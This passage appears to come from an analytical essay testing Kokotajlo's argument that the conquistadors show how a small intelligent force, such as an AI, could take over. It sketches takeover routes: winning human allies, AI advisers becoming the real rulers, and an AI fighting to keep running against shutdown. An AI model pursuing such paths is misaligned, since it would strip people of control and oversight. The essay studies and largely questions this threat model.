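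Kokotajlo's own figures support them. At the final assault on Tenochtitlan in May 1521, about 1,000 of Cortés's roughly 100,000 soldiers were Spaniards. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in number. Arreguín-Toft's list of wars doesn't go back to 1521, but even if it did, his rule excluding wars in which the two sides became evenly matched would probably have kept this one out.

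The Spanish also had local allies in Peru, though they are harder to count. According to HistoryNet, when the Incas besieged Cuzco in 1536, the garrison had 196 Spaniards and some 500 Chachapoya and Cañari allies. The science writer Heather Pringle describes a study of skeletons from two Inca cemeteries near Lima, which suggests that Andean people fought on the Spanish side there too.

The role of disease is more controversial. In a passage in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), Restall names disease, native disunity and Spanish steel as the main causes of the conquest. He thinks Cortés and Pizarro would very likely have failed if any one of the three had been missing. But Dyck's review of eight recent histories, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (2024), reports that R. Alan Covey plays down both disease and technology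 in Peru. Kokotajlo at first responded to critics by limiting his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", then withdrew that limit after reading three histories.

The Peruvian case suggests that the limit was reasonable. Lakeman estimates that smallpox killed around 200,000 people in the Inca empire, only 2 or 3 percent of the population. But the dead included the emperor and his chosen heir, and two of the emperor's other sons then fought a four-year civil war. Pizarro arrived as it was ending. A disease that killed as many farmers but spared the royal family might have helped him much less.

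The economic historian Philip Hoffman points out in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* that Chinese, Japanese or Middle Eastern invaders would have had the same immunity. Disease therefore can't explain why the conquerors were European, though it could still explain why a few hundred of them were enough.

Albuquerque is Kokotajlo's best reply to the argument about disease, since Albuquerque succeeded without its help and against people who had guns. However, he took ports rather than empires. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) argue in *Arms and the Asian* that the difference in weapons was very large in America but not in Asia, and that 168 men could not have destroyed India's Mughal Empire. The political scientist Jason Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that early European expansion depended on local allies and especially on deference to powerful non-Western states. According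 to a New York Journal of Books review of Sharman's book *Empires of the Weak*, the Europeans gained control of the sea largely by default, because the great Asian empires cared mostly about land. A Chinese fleet defeated a Portuguese squadron in 1522.

In two of Kokotajlo's cases, a small force conquered an empire with the help of disease and unfamiliar weapons. The force in the third case had neither advantage, but it didn't conquer an empire. A later case better shows how a small force can win a large territory without them. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the British East India Company defeated the ruler of Bengal, whose army of about 50,000 had plenty of cannons. Clive had some 3,000 troops, most of them Indian, and had secretly arranged for one of the enemy's commanders, Mir Jafar, to change sides. Eight years later the company won the right to collect Bengal's taxes.

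### The expeditions that failed

Three successes could be a misleading sample. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquerors from one small region within a few decades can hardly be a coincidence, and that the Spaniards did not have many failures for every success. Restall disagrees about the failures, writing in the passage in Far Outliers that failed expeditions outnumbered successful ones. He mentions early attempts on Yucatán and a journey into the Amazon. Dyck describes another failure, Pedro de Alvarado's attempt to take the north of the Inca empire. Many of the Indigenous people Alvarado had forced to join him died in the snow of the Andes, and he arrived to find a rival Spaniard already there.

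In the talk, Kokotajlo accepts that perhaps six to twelve parties wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. He adds that there were no other empires as large as those of the Aztecs and Incas to conquer. This is a fair defence, but it suggests that empires were easier to take than scattered peoples. Lakeman says that only about 100,000 ethnic Incas ruled an empire of 8–10 million people, and that every able-bodied man owed the state three months' work a year. The Spaniards could take over that system by replacing the people at the top. Humanity as a whole has no single ruler to capture, although individual states do have governments.

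Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process that starts small. Each victory brings in new allies for the next battle, and defeated rivals can become allies too. This can work, but it usually fails because it takes many successes in a row. A force that starts with a thousandth of its opponent's strength and doubles with every success needs ten in a row to draw level. It gets there about one time in three if each attempt has a 90 percent chance of success, and about one time in nine if each has an 80 percent chance. Looking only at the forces that survived would therefore make the method seem much more reliable than it is.

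### Which advantages resemble intelligence

The Aztecs and Incas were as intelligent as the Spaniards, so the conquests are not examples of a smarter species defeating a less intelligent one. They are relevant to AI only if superior intelligence could substitute for the advantages the Spaniards actually had.

Intelligence could not have replaced the Spaniards' immunity to smallpox. An AI would not catch human diseases, but only because it is a machine. Intelligence also could not have created the hatred that the Tlaxcalans already felt for the Aztecs, though a clever outsider would notice and exploit it sooner.

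Making steel takes a great deal of knowledge, and an AI might well invent something as useful. But Cortés brought his swords with him, while a new AI would have only designs until somebody built them. Far Outliers quotes Restall's judgement that a steel sword was worth more than a horse, a gun and a mastiff put together. If so, an invader who knew how to make steel but had no swords would probably have lost the first battle.

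Diplomacy and timing are the closest match. Kokotajlo suggests that superior intelligence might give an AI the benefits that the conquerors got from experience. It could probably give some of them, since much of experience is knowing what others are likely to do. But the Incas were skilled diplomats too. Lakeman notes that they had conquered most of their territory in about sixty years, usually by bribing or threatening local rulers before fighting them. They had no experience of Spaniards, however. People facing an AI might have the same problem, although they know the history of Cortés's conquest.

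Kokotajlo argues that if the conquerors had no advantage in cunning, the case that an AI could take over is even stronger, because they succeeded without one. This follows only if nothing else explains their success. If they won because of smallpox and steel, their success is little evidence that a new AI with no equivalent of either could take over.

He also notes that Cortés knew almost nothing about Mexico when he landed. This partly answers Grace's doubt about how an AI would get unwritten knowledge, because Cortés learned from local people. Malintzin, an enslaved Indigenous woman, interpreted for him, and Tlaxcaltec guides knew the roads and the enemy's tactics. An AI could likewise learn from human allies what it could not find in books, but it would first have to win them over.

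### Why an AI could not win as insurgents do

Modern insurgents have usually defeated strong foreign powers by outlasting them. Cortés and Pizarro won differently, since they were the foreigners. SuperSummary's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* reports Restall's point that the native peoples were defending their homes and families, while the Spaniards had "nothing more to lose than their lives" and could adapt more easily. Mack would expect the side fighting for its survival to show greater resolve. The Aztecs did, holding Tenochtitlan through a siege of nearly three months, but they still lost.

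The Incas later tried something closer to an insurgency. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536 and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco. Although the Incas knew the ground and had popular support, the Spaniards had come to settle permanently, and Manco's successors held out in the mountains only until 1572.

France could withdraw from Algeria and survive as a country, but humanity would have nowhere to withdraw to in a war with an AI. People might still concede a more limited aim. If an AI only wanted to keep running, for example, a government might decide that shutting it down wasn't worth the fight, much as governments have granted rebels autonomy. An AI that wanted to rule everyone could not win by waiting for its opponent to leave. It would also start without popular support, and its only refuge would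 be data centres on land that people control.

Insurgents have sometimes beaten governments that had no other country to withdraw to. These cases are a better guide to a civil war between people and AIs, which Goldstein thinks is possible. Mao's communists began as guerrillas but won by becoming the stronger side, with a larger army than the Nationalists by 1949. Fidel Castro's forces never matched Batista's army in Cuba, but its soldiers stopped fighting for Batista, who fled. Castro won because enough Cubans would accept him in Batista's place. The Taliban's largely negotiated return to power in 2021 resembled Castro's victory.

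### Where the allies would come from

Kokotajlo suggests imagining a war between two human sides, one with AI advisers, instead of a war between humans and robots. The side with AI wins, and by the end its advisers have somehow become the real rulers. This part of the analogy fits best because it requires only that people have enemies they fear more than the AI, not smallpox or an army of machines.

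The Tlaxcaltecs wanted to use the Spaniards against the Aztecs, and they succeeded. According to Dyck, Restall has said that the phrase "native allies" is misleading because local leaders often formed the alliances themselves. But the Tlaxcaltecs misjudged what would happen after the Aztecs' defeat. Carballo explains that Mesoamerican empires taxed their subjects but left local politics and religion largely alone, whereas Spain meant to rule directly. The Tlaxcaltecs therefore expected a much looser empire than the one they got, though they kept some self-government for the rest of the century. A state that used an AI against a rival could likewise judge correctly how useful the AI would be in the war but misjudge what it would do afterwards.

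Kokotajlo wonders why no local ruler played the badly divided Spaniards off against each other. Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force sent to arrest him, and Pizarro's men later fought a civil war. Kokotajlo thinks the Spaniards' superior cunning is only part of the answer. Another likely reason is that more Spaniards kept arriving, so a ruler who destroyed one faction would soon have faced another. An AI with no outside supporters could not count on such reinforcements and would have to get them from other AIs, human allies or its own industry.

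If it did, it would no longer be materially weak. By the time of a decisive fight, it might have an army as large as its opponent's, as Cortés did by May 1521. The roughly even record of weak sides since 1950 would then be a poor guide to its chances.
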